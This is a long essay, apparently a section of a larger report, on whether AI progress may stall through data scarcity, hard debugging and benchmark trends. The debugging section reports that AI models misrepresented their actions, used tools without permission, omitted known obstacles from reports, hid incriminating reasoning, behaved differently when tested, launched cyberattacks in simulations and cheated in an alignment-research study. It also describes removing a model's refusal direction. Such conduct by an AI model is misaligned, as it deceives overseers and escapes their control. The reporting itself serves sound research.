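Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate of when developers will have used all public human writing. In a revised version with figures up to 2024, they estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of it is spam or otherwise poor, and they expected only 10–40% to be usable after removing duplicates. But developers can train a model on good text more than once. Adjusted for both quality and repeated use, the stock was equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens.

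The largest training sets at the time held 10–15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would pass 400 trillion in 2028. The team's median estimate for when the stock would be used up was also 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. They expected it to run out about a year sooner if developers trained small models with five times the usual number of tokens per parameter.

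After reaching this "data wall", developers could still train on the whole stock of text, but they could no longer count on the next training set being larger. The web grows far too slowly to help, at about 3% a year by the estimate Kim and colleagues use. If the corrected scaling law still held at 400 trillion tokens, limited data would add only 0.0095 to the loss, about an eighth of what it added for Chinchilla. But that is 800 times the largest data set in the original experiments, and the uncertainty in E alone is about 0.03, so the formula cannot show how much improvement would remain.

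Villalobos and colleagues considered several other sources of training data. Paying 10 million people to write all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks hold enough text to delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate privacy. Images and video would not be enough to prevent the shortage. The team still thought developers would probably get past the limit by using model-generated text, data from other fields, and methods that learn more from each example. All three have since become active areas of research.

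### Repeating text and spending more compute on it

The simplest way to get more from a fixed stock of text is to train on it again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to see how quickly repetition stops helping. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Useful gains continued up to about 16 passes, then faded quickly.

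The team's formula for the value of repeated text is

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass and R* a constant of about 15. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been worth as much. For 1 trillion unique tokens, four passes are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh ones and sixteen passes about 10.5 trillion. Even endless repetition is worth no more than 16 trillion.

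Kim and colleagues later showed that this ceiling depends on how developers train. They limited training data to 200 million tokens of web text but did not limit compute. With the usual recipe, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made the loss rise again, which Muennighoff's formula does not allow for. The models were overfitting, meaning they had learned quirks of the training text that did not carry over to new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

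Much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training, solved the problem. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the standard one. The researchers then trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. This worked better than training one very large model, possibly because each model learns different features of the text. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, their best combination would reach the same loss as the usual recipe with 5.17 times less data.

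Averaging many models takes a lot of computation for every answer, so the researchers also trained one small model to imitate a group of eight. It kept 83% of the benefit. When they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, their method with 4 billion tokens beat the standard method with 73 billion.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain in data efficiency. A group of models with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion. The tenfold improvement is Q Labs' own figure. The group had 180 parameters for every token, whereas Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens. Compute can evidently replace some data, but it takes a lot of compute to do so.

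Other model designs may also learn more from repeated text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, with diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps. It reports that diffusion models do better when data is scarce.

These experiments do not establish whether the data savings hold at larger scale. They used 200 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion, or 75,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues' curves suggest that the savings would persist with more data, but a developer that already uses trillions of tokens cannot easily train a model with hundreds of parameters per token. The method becomes attractive if compute keeps growing while the supply of text does not, but it offers much less if both stop growing.

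### Synthetic text and model collapse

Models can also write training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But training on such text may make each new model worse than the one before.

To test the effects of training on generated text, researchers train a model on human text, have it generate more, train the next model on that output, and repeat. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that the models gradually lose information about the original writing and that their output becomes more uniform and less realistic, which is called model collapse. Rare material is especially likely to disappear. If an idea appears in one document out of a thousand, a sample of 1,000 generated documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that sample has no example of it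 to learn from.

The usual reply is that developers can keep the human text. If the original documents stay in the training set, a rare idea cannot disappear from it through bad luck in sampling. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, among others, studied mixtures of human and generated text, and Villalobos and colleagues conclude that mixing reduces the problem to some extent. Collapse is therefore mainly a danger for developers who replace human writing with generated text. But generated text isn't necessarily useful just because it doesn't cause collapse, and some experiments found that adding more of it brought little or no benefit.

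More recent results are better. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again started with 200 million tokens of web text. They had another model rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia, then trained on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. The trained model became better at predicting ordinary web text, even though the rewrites read quite differently from it. The gain was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text, but it levelled off at about 32 rewrites.

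The team then split each original into pieces and inserted generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next. This raised the gain to 1.80 times, with less sign of levelling off. Accuracy on three simple benchmarks improved by 9% on average, compared with 5% for plain rewriting.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the rewriting model belonged to the Llama 3 family, which was trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the improvement could be knowledge passed on from that larger training set. The researchers think this does not explain all of it, partly because more capable student models benefited more. But they did not train the rewriting model on only the same 200 million tokens, so they have not shown that a frontier developer could get the same gain after using up all available text.

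Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, avoid that problem by briefly training a network on artificial, non-language data before training it on real text. For models with 3 billion parameters, this saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, in experiments that used up to 100 billion. They found no consistent evidence for earlier researchers' view that such training gives the network a head start on grammar. The method saves data at a more realistic scale than the 200-million-token experiments, although nobody yet knows why it works.

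### How much less data people need

Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. In BabyLM, a research competition that began in 2023, entrants train models on the amount of language a child might plausibly encounter. Its two main tracks allow up to 10 million and 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Llama 3's training data contained about 120,000 times as many words as the larger limit. Even if Q Labs' tenfold saving held for models of that size, the ratio would still be about 12,000 to 1.

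BabyLM aims to find ways of training with less data and to make experiments on models more relevant to how people learn. One entry that Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) list in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* puts sentences in order of difficulty. The competition concentrates on grammar, so a model that does well in it would show that a network can learn sentence structure from the amount of language a child encounters, but not that the same amount is enough to learn law or chemistry.

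Comparing word counts is also unfair to models in some ways. A child sees, touches and moves things, and gets responses from other people, none of which appears in the count. Llama 3 also learned about far more subjects than any child does, which accounts for some of the gap.

In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview, Sutskever says that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and is likely to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student because developers train them on every competition problem they can find. He also describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

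For vision and movement, Sutskever accepts the usual reply that evolution did part of the brain's training in advance. He notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human eyesight is so good. But he thinks this explanation fails for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people learn those quickly too, he argues, they must have a better way of learning than AI models do.

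That argument has a weakness, because mathematics and programming may draw on older abilities such as planning, spatial reasoning and language. Sutskever also admits that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, in which case matching human learning could require more computing power as well as a better method. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but will not discuss them publicly, so outsiders cannot assess them. His company's prospects also depend on there being something important to discover beyond scaling.

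Poor generalisation supports the argument for a stall most strongly where training examples are scarce. A model that learns inefficiently can still become competent if developers can keep producing examples, as they can in much of mathematics and programming. In fields where each example takes months to obtain, a model that needs thousands may never become competent.

### Reinforcement learning as a source of data

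When software can check the answers, reinforcement learning also supplies new data, because the model learns from its own attempts. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry trained entirely on synthetic data about geometry problems. Neither was limited by the supply of web text or by the skill of the people whose work it might otherwise have copied.

Reinforcement learning requires a lot of compute. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, as Sutskever describes it, the model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a single score. He says this is why companies can use so much compute on reinforcement learning. He also says they may already use more on it than on pretraining, although he bases that on posts on Twitter.

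By a rough calculation, a pass-or-fail result gives a model far less information than the same length of new text. The result contains at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it contains about 0.08 bits on average. A model like Chinchilla could in principle learn about 2,300 bits from 10,000 tokens of new text, even counting only the reducible loss, while an attempt of the same length at a hard problem might yield less than one bit. This comparison overstates pretraining's advantage, because most of those 2,300 bits have little to do with any task a developer cares about, whereas the pass-or-fail result is about the task itself.

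Longer tasks make this worse. If a task takes ten times as many steps, each attempt uses about ten times as much compute but still produces only one result. If the model never succeeds, training has no successes to reinforce. Developers can start with easier versions of the task and work up, but someone or something has to create them.

Developers could also score a model's work before it is finished, using a value function that estimates partway through whether an attempt is going well. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows the move was bad without finishing the game. Patel objects that such estimates may be hard to make in programming, where a wrong idea can lead to the right one after some backtracking, and attributes the concern to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Sutskever expects neural networks to be able to make them. He also says a value function would only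 speed up learning, since a model could eventually learn the same things without one.

None of this helps where nobody can write a reliable check, as with a business plan or the choice of a research question. Developers can use another model to score almost any work, but the model being trained may then learn to produce work that scores well even where the scores are wrong. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered it unclear whether generated data would help as much in these areas as it had in mathematics, and that is still the main uncertainty about using generated data.

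People learn such things without an automatic score. Patel gives the example of a junior researcher, who picks up a way of thinking by talking to a mentor and looking at the mentor's work. Companies instead have teams that build one training environment after another, each with its own tasks and scoring rules. Sutskever suspects these teams often take ideas for the environments from the benchmarks they want to do well on, which would raise test scores more than usefulness.

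Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from the real world, through users' messages, sensors or experiments, to go beyond what people already know about it. Real-world results can then show whether a model is right, but they can be slow to arrive. A program can run a test in seconds, but a drug trial takes years however fast the model is.

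## Why machine-learning systems are hard to debug

A programmer can often catch a mistake in ordinary code within seconds by running a test. When the mistake is in a model's training, the program may finish without an error message and produce a model slightly worse than it should have been. The developer may need days or weeks to notice the problem, and longer to find its cause.

### Faults that produce no error message

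Some training bugs crash the program, which makes them easy to notice. Many others let it keep running and are harder to notice because training compensates for part of the damage. A network with one broken part often learns to work around it, so its loss still falls, though not as far. Comparing the loss with the one predicted by a scaling law can help developers detect such a problem, but it doesn't identify the cause.

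The same slightly lower score can have several different causes. The problem could be in the data, for example if a program has deleted useful documents or copied others many times. It could be in the code, or in a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. The lower score could also be due to chance.

The causes also interact. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed this up as "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A model weighs its inputs together, so changing one alters the best weights for the others. If a shop's sales forecast uses the season and the temperature, and engineers remove the season, retraining shifts the weight on temperature to compensate. Another team may also be using the forecast without the engineers' knowledge, so even improving it can break something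 elsewhere. XCON's rules also interacted, but engineers could at least read them.

### What it takes to isolate one bug

Suppose a team's new small language model scores 67% on a coding test, down from 70% for the previous version. Between the two versions, the team changed the training data's spam filter, the training software, the learning rate and the script that scores the answers. The filter caused the drop, because one of its eight rules deletes documents with many unusual symbols and so removes a lot of computer code.

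The team first has to find out whether the drop is real, since two runs of an identical setup also give different scores. A rule of thumb for the number of runs needed of each version is

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation of scores between identical runs and d is the difference to detect. This many runs gives about a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If s is 1.5 points, a three-point drop needs 16 × (1.5/3)² = 4 runs of each version. A one-point drop would need 36. The team already has one run of each version, so the search goes like this:

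| Step | New training runs |
|---|---|
| Score the old model again with the new script | 0 |
| Bring the old and new versions up to four runs each | 6 |
| Undo the filter, software and learning-rate changes one at a time | 12 |
| Halve the list of eight suspect filter rules three times | 12 |
| Train with the corrected filter | 4 |
| Total | 34 |

If each run takes two days and the team can do all the runs in a round at once, the six rounds take 12 days. Programmers use the same halving method on ordinary software, where they can find one bad change among 1,000 in about ten tests, and each test may take seconds.

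An experienced engineer might find the bug in an afternoon by reading a sample of the deleted documents, but would first have to suspect the filter. The search could also take longer if two of the changes were each enough to cause the drop. Undoing either one alone would not restore the score, so the team would need another 12 runs to test the remaining combinations. Some faults appear only in very large models, which are too expensive to train 34 times.

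### Chance and leakage

Researchers have often used too few runs to rule out chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues tested well-known reinforcement learning algorithms on standard tasks, such as making a simulated animal run. They varied the settings, the code and the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices).

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes an experiment in which Henderson's team ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings but different random seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages could differ so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms. All the papers the team reviewed, including its own, had used five seeds or fewer, so some published improvements may have been luck.

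Fixing the seed does not remove all randomness. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and tiny differences can grow over many updates. For this reason, *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines each source of randomness separately.

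These experiments used small networks and algorithms from before 2018. Pretraining varies less from run to run, since scaling laws would not fit so well otherwise. But reinforcement learning is now a large part of how developers train language models, and the largest runs cost too much to repeat with several random seeds.

A fault can also raise a score, which gives people less reason to look for it. One such fault is leakage, in which information from the test reaches the model during training. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed to do far better than older statistical methods such as logistic regression. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex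 models did not substantially outperform logistic regression.

Most of those papers were by scientists applying machine learning to their own subjects, but AI developers can make similar mistakes. Test questions circulate on the web and can end up in pretraining data. Developers can also run a test incorrectly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the report's change log, the company revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, 19 days later because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

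### The "alchemy" dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, argued in a prize acceptance speech at one of the main machine-learning conferences that the field had become alchemy. He quoted an engineer whose error rate had jumped from under 25% to almost 100% after another team changed how a software library rounded numbers. Rahimi acknowledged that alchemy had produced useful things, and thought it was good enough for a photo-sharing service. But people were starting to use machine learning in areas such as health care, and he wanted researchers to run simple experiments more often to explain why its methods worked.

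Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers had built steam engines before physicists worked out thermodynamics, and that useful inventions often come before the theory. He also argued that the demand for theory had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked.

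AI has improved enormously since 2017, so LeCun has been right so far that the field could advance without much theory. Rahimi's complaint about understanding also holds up. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network and speeds up training. Its inventors thought it helped by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues deliberately made those inputs unstable and found that the method still helped, so the accepted explanation was probably wrong. By then, developers had used the method successfully for three years. Engineers can use a method without knowing why it works, but it is then much harder for them to guess what went wrong when it fails.

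### Records of large training runs

Meta has published unusually detailed records of its large training runs. In 2022 it released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, along with the logbook its engineers kept. They trained the model on 992 chips over about two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers replaced more than 100 machines.

Several times, the loss also shot up and did not recover. The engineers then went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate and resumed training. They once switched to a simpler method of updating the parameters, but progress flattened and they switched back. They had noticed warning signs, such as unusually large numbers in the network's last layer, but they chose the remedies largely by trial and error.

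Two years later, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, 16 times as many as OPT-175B. In one 54-day period it counted 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. It attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant manual work. Training was productive more than 90% of the time, and the team did not have to intervene to correct the learning itself.

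These two records are evidence against the idea that large runs become unmanageable as they grow, at least for failures that stop the run. They are weaker evidence about silent faults. Meta attributed six of the unexpected interruptions to chips that gave wrong results without reporting an error, but it could count only the cases it caught.

OpenAI has collected 20 subtle problems from its own research and engineering, including unexplained drops in performance, odd training measurements and small mistakes in code. Each delayed a major project by at least a day, and some influenced the outcome of large training runs and product launches. The cases show that experts with full access to the code and logs can need more than a day to find one cause. They don't show how common such problems are, because OpenAI chose them to test its models. Delays of a few days would not stall progress unless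 they became much longer or more frequent.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers also have to find faults in how a model behaves, and fixing one may leave another in place or make it worse. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did so in the test.

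OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays a report in The Wall Street Journal, says that the new model had overcome an earlier problem with "laziness" but misrepresented its actions to users more often and used outside tools without asking for permission. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described safety and alignment as involving a "trade-off". Training that rewards a model for persisting with hard tasks might also reward it for getting around restrictions, but these reports do not establish that this caused Astra's behaviour.

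OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. That gap is an imprecise measure of repair time, because OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems for part of it. The company resumed training after cutting off those systems' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

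The new model still has related faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. A similar fault was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and it adjusted the conditions under which they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also gave more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, a developer may wrongly conclude that a fault has gone.

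Different tests can also give conflicting results. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on OpenAI's own scope test. But in simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, it carried out cyberattacks on its own initiative significantly more often than its two predecessors, as AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. The institute published these results on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation. OpenAI had already cautioned in the model's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

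### Can automation make debugging cheaper?

Better tools could weaken the case for a stall by making faults easier to trace and repair. Interpretability research has traced some behaviour to specific patterns inside a network. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference gave them a direction in the network's activity that largely controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. An engineer who knows this can edit the behaviour directly, but most faults probably can't be traced to such a simple pattern.

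Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this evidence may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Coding agents could take over much of the search for bugs. OpenAI tests its models by giving them the code and records from its 20 bottlenecks and one attempt to explain what caused each one. GPT-5.2-Codex did no better on this test than the version before it. OpenAI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra on diagnosing failed research experiments. Based on this and other tests, it concluded that the model was its first public release to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. It had earlier equated that level with a capable mid-career research engineer. However, a tendency to leave out known obstacles is a serious weakness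 in a debugging assistant, because its users need to know exactly what failed.

The most direct evidence for automated repair comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study with close ties to Anthropic. The study used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with a user's mistakes. Five agents worked on each failure and shared their results. An agent would propose a training method, write it up and submit the code to another model that checked for cheating. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

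A separate program measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one each method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although the ordinary average would be 53%. The agents therefore had to look for methods that worked on every test. When the researchers had them improve results on a single test, the gains did not generalise.

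For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also reduced the problem on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' best result was partly luck because it was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

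They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation raised its score. None of the 39 became a reported result.

The check for side effects was fairly loose. It rejected a method only if a model's score for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions fell so far that the 95% confidence intervals before and after did not overlap. On a test of 500 questions, a method that lowered the score from 70% to 67% would pass, so the check could miss a fault as large as the one in the filter example.

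Because fixing one failure can worsen another, the researchers also tried to fix all ten at once. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers rejected any solution that made any of the failures significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a behavioural audit. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

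The agents in this study reduced failures that people had already identified and could measure. They did not discover unknown faults or have to find the causes of known ones. Most of the experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The method also depends on fast experiments. At 30 minutes each, 150 training runs take 75 hours on one chip. If a fault appeared only after an agent had worked for three days, testing 150 methods would take 450 days, or 90 days with five tests running at once. Chen and colleagues expect such delays to slow alignment research more than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training another model to predict which experiments will work, so that developers need to run fewer long ones.

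## Benchmark trends and earlier claims that progress had stopped

If a shortage of data and slow debugging were already stopping developers from improving their best models, benchmark scores should have levelled off. Since 2018, critics have repeatedly said that this had happened or soon would. They often described real limits of the method then in use, but developers added new methods and scores kept rising. It is less clear how much the scores reflect general capability, because most benchmarks use tasks that a program can check, and none has a unit for capability.

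### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR combined three benchmarks because no single one had both questions easy enough for a model from 2019 and questions hard enough for one from 2025, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One contains 66 single-step software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR put all the tasks on one scale by using the time they take people.

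METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve for each model. The curve predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The gap can be much larger. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

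METR plots these horizons against release dates, usually on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height. On that scale, steady doubling gives a straight line, a slowdown would bend the line towards the horizontal, and a stall would keep it flat for years.

The human task times are a weak point in METR's time horizons, because METR averages the successful attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the calculation with more realistic uncertainty. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since people who gave up would have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are half what they should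 be, correcting them doubles every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, for example if METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

### How Epoch AI calculates the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about 50 benchmarks, most of which any given model has never taken. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a forum essay on measuring AI, sets out the formula that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to connect them:

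S = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

S is a model's score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is large if a small difference in capability produces a large difference in score. A program looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and three successive models improve by equal steps:

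| Capability C | Old benchmark (D = 0) | New benchmark (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

Someone who saw only the old benchmark would think progress had nearly stopped between the second and third models. The ECI avoids this mistake as long as enough models have scores on both benchmarks. In a stall, new models would fail to beat older ones even on benchmarks where many questions remained unsolved.

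Epoch's scale is arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a value of 2.7, then changed the scale so that GPT-5's value became 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 20% more capable than one at 125.

### Four claims that progress had hit a wall

The table gives Epoch AI's published ECI values and time horizons from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | ECI |
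|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

In January 2018, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which suggested that progress in deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, might soon stall. He listed ten limits, including its need for large amounts of data, its poor transfer to new situations and the difficulty of engineering with it. He wanted researchers to keep using deep learning but combine it with other methods. That May, Filip Piekniewski, who worked on computer vision and robotics, went further in a blog post, *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*. He argued that deep learning did not scale, because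 developers were using far more compute for modest gains, and that the problems with self-driving cars would show it had been overhyped.

Self-driving cars did take much longer than their developers had promised, and the limits Marcus listed on data and engineering remain. But no AI winter followed, and scaling turned out to be deep learning's main strength. The ECI does not go back that far, but on GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, models passed the human baseline by mid-2019. That was weaker evidence of progress than it looked because, as Second Thoughts points out, language models already beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 and were still useless for most tasks.

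Marcus returned to the subject in March 2022 with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus magazine. He claimed that neural networks were too unreliable for serious uses, that scaling laws were only observed regularities that might stop holding, and that the measured improvements did not amount to understanding. He again recommended combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols.

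He was right that scale would not fix models' unreliability, since they still confidently state falsehoods. Some later successes also fit his recommendation, such as AlphaGeometry, which pairs a neural network with a program that makes logical deductions. But as a forecast of scores, the article soon proved wrong. In the month the article appeared, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A year later, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and its time horizon was eight times that of GPT-3.5.

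In November 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and was not reliably better at coding. A month later Ilya Sutskever told a conference that the field had reached "peak data" and that pretraining as people knew it would end. He named agents, synthetic data and longer reasoning as possible ways forward, but many commentators took his narrower claim about pretraining to mean that AI progress was ending.

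The reports about Orion seem to have been accurate. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and within months withdrew it from its paid service for software developers. Yet benchmark scores rose fast that year, mainly because AI developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25% between January and October. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it rose from about 10% to 25%. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, so a limit on pretraining had not stopped capabilities from improving.

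In August 2025, Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The same month, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better than it already was, and argued that refining models after pretraining brought smaller gains than scaling once had.

GPT-5 was a modest step from the models just before it. It scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a model can infer the rule behind a few coloured-grid puzzles, and a rival model from xAI scored higher. But Epoch estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which made it a poor test of what scaling could still do. People may also have been wrong to compare it with those recent models instead of GPT-4. Lewis notes that on an early version of Epoch's index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch suggested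 that the later step felt smaller because OpenAI had released so many models in between, but warned that its estimates for the oldest models were unreliable.

Scores then rose faster than before. GPT-5.2 passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, made up of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When it was released, the best model scored 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, although Epoch corrected and shortened the test in between. The ECI grew by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with fewer than 10 a year between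 GPT-4 and o1.

People who expected fast progress have also guessed too low. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

All four predictions failed, but each time developers had another way to improve their models and enough money to try it, so the failures do not prove that a fifth prediction would fail. They are better evidence against a common assumption in these debates, that if one method has reached its limits, the whole field has too.

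### METR's update of 20 November 2026

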